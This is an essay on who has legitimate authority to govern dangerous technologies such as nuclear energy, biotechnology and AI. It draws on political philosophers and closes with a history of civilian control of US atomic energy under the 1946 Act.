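# The need for rules on dangerous technologies and the right to make them

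## Whether a rule is needed, and who may make it

Nuclear energy, biotechnology and artificial intelligence can all seriously harm people who never chose to be involved with them. Governments, scientists and companies have drawn up rules for each, covering who may hold the materials, which experiments may go ahead and what a product may do for its users. People argue about how dangerous these technologies are, and about whether the government, committee or company making the rules has any right to tell others what to do. Political philosophers call the second question one of legitimacy. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about who should govern the technology.

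It is easy to slide from the danger to the governor without noticing. The slide goes something like this:

1. This technology could kill a great many people.
2. So it needs rules.
3. So we should control it.

The move from 1 to 2 is fairly plausible, although a bad enough rule could do more harm than the danger. The move from 2 to 3 doesn't work as it stands, because neither of the first two lines mentions "us". They would support the conclusion equally well if "we" were the defence ministry, the company that invented the technology, or the dozen professors who understand it, and those conclusions can't all be true. So the argument needs a further premise about this particular "we", such as that voters chose us, that we know the most, or that everyone else would be worse. That premise may well be true, but someone has to argue for it separately, because more evidence for line 1 doesn't support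 it.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) point out in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that international institutions face the same problem. Every government might agree that world trade needs an institution to regulate it, and that any of several candidates would be better than none, yet they would still back different candidates because their interests and morals differ. By contrast, hardly anyone minds whether traffic keeps left or right, as long as it all keeps to the same side. Rules for a dangerous technology are much more like rules for trade, because they settle who gets to own, sell and study it.

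### A good institution with no claim on you

The philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) gave the standard account of the gap in *Justification and Legitimacy*, writing about states. On his account, justifying the state means answering the anarchist, who thinks that no state could be morally acceptable or worth having. This requires describing a kind of state that could really exist, and showing that it is on balance morally permissible and that people have good reason to prefer it to any workable life without a state.

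That answer leaves out a state's actual dealings with particular people, which are what legitimacy is about. Simmons defines legitimacy as a complex moral right to be the only body that imposes binding duties on certain people, to have them comply, and to use force if they don't. Following John Locke, he thinks a state gets this right over a person only through such dealings, centrally that person's free and informed consent.

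Simmons compares the state to an insurance company that is efficient, charitable and cheap. It is good that the company exists, and its customers are right to be pleased with it, but this does not entitle it to enrol you without your consent and send you a bill. Simmons grants that a state does far more important work than an insurer, but he denies that this changes the principle. In his view, a state that had imposed itself by force would have no more right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects would, even if it protected everybody and did nothing else.

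Simmons argues that good treatment doesn't normally give a right to command. For example, a neighbour who weeds your garden unasked does not get to decide what you plant. Simmons is replying to the objection that the relationship already exists because a good state is, by definition, one that treats its subjects well.

Immanuel Kant's argument is harder for Simmons to answer. Kant held that nobody's rights are secure outside a state, so a person who stays outside one wrongs the neighbours simply by living near them. In his view, everyone therefore has a duty to join a state, and the same argument shows both why we need states and why we must obey them. John Rawls and many later philosophers hold a milder view, that power is legitimate when it follows a constitution that reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse, whether or not they ever did. Simmons answers that even if I ought to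 choose something, it doesn't follow that I chose it. He adds that states can manage without everyone joining, and that a person who refuses is eccentric and perhaps unneighbourly, but poses only a minor threat that is easy to counter.

This last reply may not fully apply to dangerous technologies. It relies on the refuser being harmless enough to leave alone, and a single laboratory that ignores a containment rule might undo the caution of all the others. Simmons allows for such cases, since he accepts a duty to join where joining is the only way to meet some other moral duty. A grave enough danger may therefore oblige everyone to live under some common rule, but that doesn't establish who may make the rules. Simmons raises the same objection to Kant, arguing that a duty to enter some civil society does not by itself create a duty to obey the particular state in which one happens to live.

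Simmons believes that no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects, because so few of them consented in the way he requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) recounts David Hume's earlier objection that consent is a poor test for states, since almost all of them began in violence. If every candidate fails the test, it doesn't help much in choosing between a regulator and a company. Buchanan and Keohane think standards built for states are too strong for global bodies, since most of these don't wield force. They ask only that the officials be morally justified in making the rules, and that the people under the rules have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they like each rule. So one can accept the gap Simmons describes without accepting that only individual consent can close it.

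### Power used well by the wrong people

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, starts from power rather than from the state, which makes his scheme easier to apply to companies. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), he defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. He asks what power is for, how its holders use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates the last question with a bail hearing, where Magistrate Smith gets to set the conditions because Smith is the magistrate and Joe is not, even if Joe might set better ones.

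Lazar's "how" standard requires the powerful to keep to the smallest range of power that their purpose needs. They must follow public rules, treat like cases alike and let people see and answer the evidence against them. People must also have an effective way to challenge the decisions of the powerful and eventually to replace those who make them. His answer to the "who" question is authorisation, meaning that people have the right to exercise power over others when those others have given it to them, typically through a democratic process. Without authorisation, some people stand above the rest and the community isn't governing itself. He rejects the view that using power wisely is enough to earn the right to it.

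An institution can pass one of these tests and fail another. In a handout with the same title, Lazar says that Facebook's Oversight Board, the panel that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts, is "legitimate but lacks authority". He gives the example in a single line, but his criteria suggest the reasoning. Such a panel can publish its rules, hear appeals and give reasons, but the public whose speech it regulates never appointed it. His opposite case is Australia's treatment of immigrants and asylum seekers, where he thinks the government has the authority to decide but exercises it in the wrong way.

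For Lazar, the moral importance of a task can override a lack of authority when the people with authority are set on something deeply wrong and the only way to do right is to act without permission. Anyone who believes that a technology might kill millions will be tempted to think they are in this situation, and perhaps they sometimes are. But the exception is for cases of overwhelming need, and it seems a weak justification for a permanent regulator.

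Simmons calls a state "legitimate" when it has the right to rule particular people, while Lazar uses the word for power-holders who respect the limits on their power. Lazar calls their right to hold that power "authority". The Oversight Board is therefore legitimate in Lazar's sense but not in Simmons's, though the two need not disagree about the board itself.

From here on, legitimacy means the right of a particular actor to make and enforce rules over particular people. It consists of proper authority, which is the actor's standing as the right one to decide, and procedural legitimacy, which covers limits, public reasons and appeal. Justification means the reasons for having a rule or an institution of some kind at all, whoever runs it. In these terms, the board has procedural legitimacy but lacks proper authority.

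### Popularity and ownership

Believing that someone has a right to rule is different from that person having the right. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for the belief. He called a regime legitimate when people accept its authority, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. Many social scientists have reasonably followed him, since they want to explain why people obey. But Buchanan and Keohane note that when people argue over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate, they are not arguing about what people think of it. Simmons adds that if belief were enough, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination. People who have been deceived may also refuse to support a government that has every right to govern them.

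This report calls the belief perceived legitimacy. Surveys can measure it, and it matters in practice because an institution that nobody accepts will struggle to get anything done. Some recent advice on AI is mainly about perceived legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends making AI rules in the places the public already expects law to come from, so that people can see who wrote them. The real authority may also lie there, but showing that takes a separate argument.

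A company doesn't need to be elected to decline to build a weapon or to refuse to sell to a customer it distrusts. Lazar recognises that some decisions, such as whether to give a gift, rightly belong to one person, who owes nobody a particular answer. Refusing to make or sell something often looks like such a decision, but telling other firms what they may build does not, nor does setting the terms on which the public may speak or get information.

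The awkward cases lie in between, because a seller's conditions can work much like laws. The usual defence is that customers agreed to them. Lazar's handout dismisses the agreement people give to digital platforms as "junk consent" and notes that the platforms also have large effects on others who never agreed to anything. He doubts that competition will help much when users go where other users already are. Openness doesn't give an owner the authority to govern either. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published the principles it wants the model to follow, and *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects that publishing a document doesn't make its writers answerable to the people it governs. This objection seems right, though it doesn't affect the company's freedom not to build a product.

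### Five questions for a would-be governor

Five questions cover most of what people dispute when someone proposes to govern a dangerous technology.

1. Need: what danger calls for a rule?
2. Authorisation: who gave this actor the power, and were they entitled to?
3. Competence: would it decide better than the available alternatives?
4. Interest: does it gain from its own decisions?
5. Correction: can affected parties contest, overrule or replace it?

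Need is a matter of justification, and one can settle it without naming a governor. The other questions are about the governor.

A treaty body gets its authorisation from the states that created it, but Buchanan and Keohane observe that many states are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights, so it is hard to see how their consent could confer much authority. People must also be able to check who has been authorised. Lazar imagines a town that has a computer secretly pick 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up rubbish that you didn't drop. The stranger may be one of the thousand but cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has not given its constables any authority.

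Philosophers disagree about how much competence counts towards the right to make rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz held that the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. If Raz is right, a sufficiently expert body has a serious claim to authority. Critics think this view leads easily to guardianship, meaning rule by a specially qualified minority, and David Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy. Either way, a body must be compared with the alternatives that exist. A ministry that knows little about a technology may still know more than any other available body that doesn't sell it.

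Self-interest distorts decisions even when everyone means well. Lazar describes how governments left platforms to enforce online copyright, freeing them from liability if they promptly block pirated material. It is cheapest for the platforms to block too much, so they have in effect rewritten the law. Public bodies face a similar problem in regulatory capture, where a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees.

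Affected parties are the people who would bear the harm if the governor decided wrongly, whether or not they have a say. They may live in another country or never have heard of the technology. Correction matters most where the other answers are uncertain, because a mistaken choice of governor does less harm when someone can undo it. Buchanan and Keohane make correction part of their standard by requiring a global institution to let outsiders help revise its goals over time.

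People can also make the opposite error of concluding that a rule is unnecessary because they have discredited the governor. Simmons argues that the government of the Third Reich had no right to rule anyone and ought not to have existed, but was still justified in forbidding rape and punishing rapists, because anybody may restrain a rapist. Similarly, a company with an obvious commercial motive might propose a sensible limit on a dangerous experiment. That motive is a good reason to want someone else in charge of the limit, but it does not make the experiment less dangerous.

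## Arguments that a danger gives someone authority

People who think a danger should put them in charge usually argue that there is no time to find anyone else, that they know the most, that others will act better by obeying them, or that they are already doing the job. These arguments are sometimes good, but they tend to justify a smaller or more temporary power than the person making them has in mind.

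### Nobody else can act in time

In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff (2016) describes a case in which a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board can't treat him directly but can tell you what to do. You ought to follow the doctor's orders, even though nobody elected the doctor. This is about as strong as an argument from emergency can be, because the danger is obvious, only one person knows how to help, and everyone wants the patient to live.

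The doctor's authority is still very narrow. It covers how to save the patient, and Viehoff points out that the doctor needn't be any good at judging whether you had a duty to save the patient. It doesn't extend to unrelated matters, such as what the other passengers eat, and it ends when the plane lands and an ambulance crew comes aboard.

Emergency power should have an end date and extend only to what the emergency requires. An actor that takes such power without asking owes the people affected an explanation afterwards, because a lack of time excuses not asking them only while time is short. They can then clear the actor of blame and authorise it to continue. If they refuse, the actor should stop, even if it still thinks it was right.

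Some dangers may not allow this sequence. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that it does.

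Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve its gravest coordination problems. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

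If bombs were that easy to make, the threat of punishment wouldn't be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million can't be deterred, or over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. His general remedy combines extremely effective policing with a global authority that can make states cooperate. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the footage, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world output.

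Such a system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Bostrom concludes that it may have to exist before anyone can see the danger it is meant for. If no protective technology is ever found, the danger will never pass. The argument from emergency then supports a permanent institution, for which an end date and approval after the fact are no use. People would have to authorise whoever controls it before any emergency is visible.

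Bostrom's argument hardly narrows down who should hold that authority. He says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, either powerful multilateral institutions or a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency would do in theory. The hypothesis doesn't require them to use only fully legitimate means. He is asking what would stabilise the world, and he declines to judge whether global surveillance would be good on balance. He also warns that if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, that might end political progress for good. But a reader could accept every step of his argument and still have the United States, China and a much-strengthened United Nations as candidates. Nearly everyone agrees that nobody should blow up a city, but they would agree much less about who should run the surveillance.

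Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, there would be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Many people would then see the authorities as legitimate, but this would mainly be evidence of how frightened they were. His more promising idea is to build the system so that it runs only when several independent parties each give permission. This would limit the damage a bad person in charge could do, although someone would still have to choose the parties.

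### Knowing best

David Estlund, who named the expert/boss fallacy, accepts in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate on you comes mainly from your consent. Most people never consented to their government, so a political expert needs some other source of authority, and Estlund denies that expertise itself can be that source.

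One could add the premise that whoever knows best may rule. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan at the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund tested this premise using Catholics as an example. If it were true, we would determine whether Catholics have the right to rule by asking whether Catholicism is correct, and Catholics could settle that question themselves if they were powerful enough. Hardly any non-Catholic would accept this. Estlund notes that the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics, and the same is presumably true of virologists.

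His alternative is that expertise supports authority only when every qualified point of view could accept the claim to expertise. A mistaken view can still qualify, but a crazy or vicious one, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, does not. He admits that the exact boundary needs more work. He suspects that no division of citizens into those who know about politics and those who don't would pass this test. College graduates may know more economics, for example, but higher education might be correlated with some trait that narrows their moral outlook. Researchers know to control for race, class, gender and religion, as Caplan did, but a reasonable person could suspect that there are other such traits nobody has thought of yet.

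Experts on dangerous technologies are easy to suspect of bias, because the people who know most about a pathogen or an AI model have often chosen to spend their careers working on it. They may be right that the work is worth the risk, but people who choose such work are likely to believe that whether or not it is true.

Caplan thinks the test is close to circular. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* he says that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He regards the average American's views on economics as at least moderately crazy and vicious, and sees no reason to give people who hold them a veto. If Estlund says that these views are reasonable because they are common, then popularity has become the standard. Caplan asks how wrong a majority can be before it is too unreasonable to rule, which is a fair question that Estlund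 can't answer precisely. Still, Caplan would have to show that people who refuse to be ruled by economists are unreasonable, not just wrong about tariffs.

Estlund's question also applies to majorities. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*, he agrees that a majority bosses people just as a panel of economists would, and says that some bosses can give a good answer when people ask what makes them boss. His own answer for democracy relies on a comparison with juries. A jailer may not free a convicted prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury got it wrong. Estlund thinks verdicts have this force partly because trials do better than chance, in a way that people of many different views can recognise. If somebody proposed jury trials to a society without criminal courts, refusing them would be wrong, and he argues that a wrongful refusal can bind you just as consent would, an idea he calls normative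 consent. Competence matters on his view, since a coin toss would be perfectly fair but nobody would want to be governed by one. But competence supports the authority of a procedure that reasonable people can all see is decent, which may be less accurate than the best expert.

Jason Brennan avoids the fallacy more cleverly, in an argument Caplan quotes with approval in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan agrees that a nutritionist may not force you onto a diet, even a good one. But he argues that people who are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics should not have authority over others. His aim is to keep the incompetent from having authority, not to give it to experts because of what they know. This is a strong reply, especially when the consequences fall on third parties. For example, a legislature that doesn't know the difference between a virus and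 a bacterium seems to have a poor claim to set the rules for containing them.

But this does not easily justify rule by virologists. Disqualifying one candidate is not a reason to give the post to any other particular person. Someone must also devise the test of competence, and those who fail it may reasonably ask who gave that person the authority to do so. Estlund could say that such a test brings back the kind of comparison between citizens that he doubts all reasonable people could accept.

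Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), thinks that Estlund fails to block every argument for rule by the knowledgeable. But he still doubts that greater expertise always warrants greater authority, because different ways of deciding may make different options feasible. A committee of scientists might pick the best option it can bring about, worth 10 points, while an elected body chooses less well from better options and settles on one worth 12. This could happen if laboratories admitted government inspectors but not a panel of rival scientists. The argument is limited, since in other cases the experts would have both better options and better judgement.

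### Guardians for the bomb

Yale political scientist Robert Dahl thought that nuclear weapons made the best case for guardianship, because few policies are so complicated and none could harm so many people. He had already written in 1953 that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy (Arms Control Wonk, 2016). He nevertheless argued against guardianship. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture given in Chile and drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he says that guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and virtue, which he defines as being able and willing to pursue the public good.

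A nuclear strategist has to decide whether a nuclear war could ever be right, whether a country may risk one to deter it, what to aim at, and when it would be better to surrender. Knowing a lot about missiles doesn't help much with these questions. Dahl saw no reason to think that the small group who had set American nuclear policy were especially good at moral judgement, and he suspected that specialising might even have weakened it.

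On virtue, Dahl distinguishes guardianship from delegation. Voters can take back power they delegate to an official, but people under guardians have given it up permanently and can recover it only by revolution. He adds that many authoritarian regimes have claimed to be guardians of the common good, but that none has found a satisfactory way to choose and train its guardians or remove bad ones.

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, replies that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others, and so doubts the moral case for universal suffrage. Some people may well govern better, but a society would still have to find them, and be able to remove them if it chose the wrong people. Dahl also has a weaker argument, that a people learns by making its own mistakes. That is a good reason to let a town run its own library, but a nuclear war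 might leave nobody to learn from it.

Dahl is not very impressed by the experts' technical record either. The United States fitted its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. In 1982 the American air defence command's warning centre still had no reliable emergency power supply. A president's codes for ordering a nuclear strike are kept in a locked case called the "Football", and Dahl quotes the official in charge of the case, who wrote that no president could open it.

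These stories show only that experts make mistakes, and amateurs would presumably have made more. Dahl's argument about risk is better, because it would hold even for experts who never got a fact wrong. He borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each saves 200 on average, and Dahl says there is no single correct choice. Most people prefer the certain 200, but they switch when the experimenter words the same options differently, and sophisticated people switch as often as naive ones.

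Nuclear strategy can pose a much worse version of the same choice. One policy might offer a substantial chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but nearly every American would die if it failed. Another might make war more likely, but the war would kill only about a quarter of them. Dahl thinks there is clearly no expert answer to which policy is better.

### Ten lives in one region, five thousand in another

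The difficulty remains even when one option clearly comes out ahead on average. Imagine a plant that saves 10 lives a year in region A, perhaps by making a medicine. Each year it also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 5,000 people in region B. The sums are short:

- Expected deaths in B: 1/1,000 × 5,000 = 5 a year.
- Expected net gain: 10 − 5 = 5 lives a year.

Experts can estimate the number of lives saved, the chance of an accident and the number of people it would kill. They can also show how much an error in these estimates would matter. The plant breaks even at an accident rate of 1 in 500 a year, so if the true risk is more than double the engineers' estimate, the plant can be expected to kill more people than it saves. Over 30 years it would save 300 people in A, with about a 3% chance of at least one accident in B. Most likely, then, there would be no accident,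 and everyone would conclude that the decision had been a good one.

None of this settles whether B must bear the risk for A. It would if we assumed that one should always do whatever saves the most lives on average, regardless of whose they are. Many thoughtful people believe this and many don't, and an engineer has no more right to impose his view on the question than a shopkeeper in B has. The disagreement would matter much less if the same people shared the benefit and the danger evenly, since they could then all expect to be safer with the plant. But here A gets all the benefit and B bears all the danger. Experts could work out what it would cost to compensate B or move the plant, but they would again be informing the decision, which would not give them the right to make it.

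It seems obvious that B should have a say. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. It argues that everyone their use could affect should have a say in nuclear decisions, and since those people live all over the world, no state can govern the weapons democratically by itself.

But there are different ways of giving B a say. If A has two million people and B has half a million, A can win a joint vote and impose the plant anyway. If B has a veto, it can block a plant that would save five lives a year on balance, and if every community had such a veto, very little that posed any risk to outsiders would get built. Neither arrangement is clearly right, and knowing the expected number of deaths doesn't help in choosing between them.

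In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* Dahl proposed using panels of ordinary citizens to work through questions of this kind. A panel from both regions could learn about the accident rate from the engineers and then debate what A and B owe each other. This is attractive because the engineers would answer the technical questions without also deciding the moral ones. But somebody would still need the authority to decide how many seats B gets and whether the panel's conclusion binds anyone. A panel can help an institution that already has authority over both regions to use that authority better, but it can't easily create it.

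### Obeying in order to do what you should do anyway

Joseph Raz bases authority on helping people act on reasons they already have, so someone with authority doesn't need to be wiser about life in general. A laboratory technician, for instance, doesn't want to infect her neighbours, and she will probably be better at avoiding this if she follows the biosafety officer's instructions than if she works out the safety rules from scratch. Because the instructions serve her own purpose, she may have a duty to obey them even when one looks fussy to her. That duty doesn't depend on her having hired the officer or voted for the rules.

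Viehoff develops his own version of this argument and finds that it depends on two demanding conditions. The first is that people must be able to tell who the expert is. Suppose you get 6 out of 10 decisions about some hazard right by yourself, a true expert gets 9 out of 10 right, and a false expert is always wrong. Obeying would then improve your decisions only if you picked the true expert more than two-thirds of the time, since two-thirds of 0.9 is 0.6. The required share is lower if false experts are sometimes right, but an expert you can't recognise is still of no use to you as an authority.

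Political authority also requires that most people in a community have reason to obey the same expert. Viehoff thinks they might agree about a doctor, because anyone can see whether the patients recover. You can likewise judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit, even if you couldn't make a shoe yourself. But you can judge someone's moral record only by your own moral views. People with different views will therefore recognise different moral experts, so no single expert will have authority over them all.

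People could instead obey whoever has some visible mark, such as a title, that happens to go along with good judgement. Small children do roughly this when they obey their parents. Viehoff doubts this would work for long in politics. Ambitious people would acquire the mark without the judgement, and subjects who didn't know what the mark was for wouldn't notice that it no longer indicated good judgement.

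These objections apply to authority over what a society should do all things considered, and they don't rule out more limited kinds. Viehoff imagines citizens who have a democratically imposed duty to minimise the spread of infectious disease. If the best way to do this is to obey the government's chief scientist, the scientist may have real authority over them, but only because a democratic decision has already set the aim. Many safety rules for dangerous technologies could work this way. This kind of authority requires the public to be able to recognise scientific experts, and Viehoff warns that determined enough opponents may be able to prevent this, as climate change deniers perhaps have.

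The residents of region B might have good reason to obey the plant's safety regulator when it tells them how to evacuate, because they already want to survive and the regulator knows which roads are safe. But when it tells them to accept the plant, it helps them act on their own reasons only if they already had sufficient reason to bear this risk for A, which is the point in dispute.

Viehoff also distinguishes obeying people because they are experts from putting experts into offices that already have authority. He rejects the idea that experts are entitled to such offices. Even if their knowledge deserves a reward, the reward could be a prize or a letter of congratulation. But voters and the designers of institutions may still prefer experts, and citizens can benefit from an official's competence even if they can't assess it. A government therefore has good reason to hire virologists for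 its biosafety agency, but the agency's rules bind people because it has authority on other grounds.

### Whoever is already doing the job

After a road accident, a bystander starts directing traffic and does it well. A second bystander could do it equally well, but if some drivers followed one and some the other, they would crash. Everyone should therefore follow the person who is already directing traffic, even though that person has no special merit and nobody consented to their authority.

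Jeremy Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, gives an argument of this kind for states. It starts from a natural duty to support just institutions, which people have whether or not they agreed to it. The usual objection, which Simmons makes to Kant, is that such a duty wouldn't tie anyone to a particular state. Waldron answers that some principles of justice are limited in range, applying only among certain people, such as those who live side by side and need to know who owns what. These insiders have a duty to accept the decisions of the institution that applies the principles to them. Outsiders need only abstain from undermining the state, according to Pomona College's course notes on Waldron.

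An institution can claim this allegiance only if it is effective, meaning that it can administer the rules on matters such as property, personal security and political power. There must also be some reason to single it out from its possible rivals. Waldron thinks that plain dominance in a territory can be reason enough, because people can't secure justice there if they divide their obedience among several bodies.

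This is a good answer to anyone who holds out for a better institution that doesn't exist. It also answers Simmons's example of an efficient insurance company better than it may seem to. You and your neighbour can buy insurance from different firms, but you can't very well have different criminal courts. Containment rules for laboratories are like courts in this respect.

Under this argument, a company or ministry that sets itself up early could acquire a claim to authority that an equally good latecomer would lack, which gives everybody a reason to hurry. Waldron's requirement of justice limits the problem somewhat, because a body that serves mainly its own interests isn't doing the job that people have a duty to support. There is also a dispute about the basis for distinguishing insiders from outsiders. *Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* (2007) argues that the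 distinction fails without a theory of fairness, usually the view that people who benefit from a shared scheme must do their part in it.

Neither version gives region A's regulator much of a claim over region B. The regulator may be effective and dominant in A, but the people of B are outsiders who gain nothing from the plant. Outsiders can normally leave a foreign regulator alone because its decisions don't affect their rights, but a decision to expose 5,000 people in B to the risk of a fatal accident does affect those people's rights. If the two regions can't avoid putting each other at risk, Waldron's reasoning suggests they should have a common institution, and A's regulator can't become that institution just because it existed first.

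### Better than the available alternatives

International bodies are supposed to fill this role between states. According to *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), many writers think the power of these bodies is outgrowing the justification for their right to govern, and that the consent of states is not enough to close the gap. Buchanan and Keohane try to close it with what they call a complex standard, which combines several of the considerations above so that none has to be sufficient on its own.

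To judge whether an institution is legitimate, Buchanan and Keohane look for the continuing consent of democratic states. They also require that the institution doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, and that its conduct roughly matches its own stated procedures and goals. It must provide enough reliable information for outsiders to check its performance. Finally, it should provide a comparative benefit, which means doing its subjects some good that they couldn't otherwise get. They treat most of these standards as strengthening or weakening a claim to legitimacy, so an institution that does poorly on one of them may still have a fairly good claim. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the standards to places that have neither a strong government nor a genuine democratic public.

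An institution can pass the test of comparative benefit without being the best imaginable. Its legitimacy comes into question when an alternative would provide significantly greater benefits, is feasible and morally acceptable, and wouldn't be too burdensome to switch to. The test sensibly considers both competence and who is already in place. The fact that an institution already works counts in its favor, but it counts for less if people could readily replace the institution with something better. The comparison can be difficult when nobody has tried the alternative.

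Comparative benefit would be a dangerous test to use alone, because when the danger is great enough, almost any working institution is better than none. It therefore matters that Buchanan and Keohane combine it with consent and accountability. Suppose that A's health ministry could approve the plant today, while a joint commission with B would take two years to set up. Waiting would lead to 20 deaths in A and avoid 10 expected deaths in B, so involving B would mean about 10 more deaths on average. The ministry could reasonably say that these are many deaths to accept for a better procedure. If A went ahead for that reason, it would be relying on the argument from emergency, which would give the ministry authority over the risk to B for at most two years. After that the commission could take over, and it would need the power to close the plant.

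## Control of atomic energy in the United States

*Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy* recounts that in August 1945 President Harry Truman announced he would ask Congress for a commission to control the production and use of atomic power in the United States. Generals, politicians and physicists all wanted strict control of atomic energy, but they spent the next year arguing over who should exercise it.

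### Generals, physicists and civilians

The War Department acted first, drafting the May–Johnson bill, which was named after its two congressional sponsors and reached Congress on 3 October 1945. According to Garisto's *December 1945* (2021), the bill would have put a commission of military and civilian experts in charge of all forms of atomic energy. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison for ten years.

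General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill along with two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they told the House that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse. That was a good reason to keep atomic energy out of private hands, but not a reason to put army officers on the commission, since government control didn't have to mean military control.

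Robert Oppenheimer and a few other famous physicists accepted the bill, some with misgivings, but many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories did not. They had put up with military control of their research during the war and saw no reason for it in peacetime, when they wanted to talk to each other freely again. Edward Levi, a law professor whom the Chicago scientists recruited, objected that the bill amounted to a judgement about how research is best done, which he thought the government shouldn't make (Nuclear Museum).

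By the end of October, people at the four main Manhattan Project sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement designed to prevent military control of atomic energy.

The scientists had an interest in the outcome, since the bill threatened their working lives. They also had great prestige. The National WWII Museum, in *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, quotes an article of the time that called them "awesome creatures indeed". Knowing how to build a bomb didn't make them experts on whether officers or civilians should control it. Their knowledge was relevant to secrecy, though, because they could judge how much of the physics other countries would soon work out for themselves. It also helps their case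 that they didn't seek the power for themselves but asked Congress to give it to civilians whom the President would nominate and the Senate would confirm.

Groves also opposed McMahon's bill. He thought it was too weak on security, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, and he didn't want civilians to have custody of the bombs. He lost on custody, and Congress passed the bill in July 1946. Truman signed it on 1 August as the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

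The Act created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, who could hold no other job. The President could remove them for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb. Companies could run these plants under contract but couldn't own them.

The armed forces kept a smaller role. One of their members had to head the Commission's weapons division, and a committee of officers could appeal the Commission's decisions to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and through them to the President, who would decide the matter. The President had to consent at least once a year to the making of bombs, and could order the Commission to hand them over to the armed forces. The May–Johnson bill would have let officers and civilians share control, whereas the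 Act gave control to civilians.

Congress also gave itself a role through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose nine senators and nine representatives handled every bill on the subject. No more than five of the nine members from either house could belong to the same party. The Commission had to keep the Committee "fully and currently informed", and it couldn't license any commercial use of atomic energy until Congress had had 90 days to consider a report on that use. Courts could review the Commission's decisions. On paper the Commission was well designed, because elected officials had created it and could monitor it, and its members couldn't profit from another job.

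### Secrets and outside critics

The scientists had less success on secrecy. They had campaigned against ten-year sentences, but a spying incident in February 1946 led Congress to tighten the bill, and the final law had a maximum penalty of death. A court could impose it only if the offender had meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. Someone who passed on a secret with only "reason to believe" that it would help a foreign country could still be sentenced to ten years.

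The definition of a secret probably did more than the penalties to keep critics out. "Restricted data" covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. All of it was secret until the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. An outsider who suspected the Commission of a mistake might therefore need its permission to see the evidence.

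Some of this secrecy was justified, since nobody should publish a design for a bomb. But the rule also covered power stations, which people would one day live next to. Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the government's published account of the bomb project, thought the people of a free country should debate the questions it raised. *Atomic Secrecy*, which quotes him, also describes a bomb test in Nevada in April 1953. Fallout from the test reached New York State, and children in southern Utah took in high levels of radioactive iodine. These children were plainly affected parties, and their parents had no way to contest the test beforehand.

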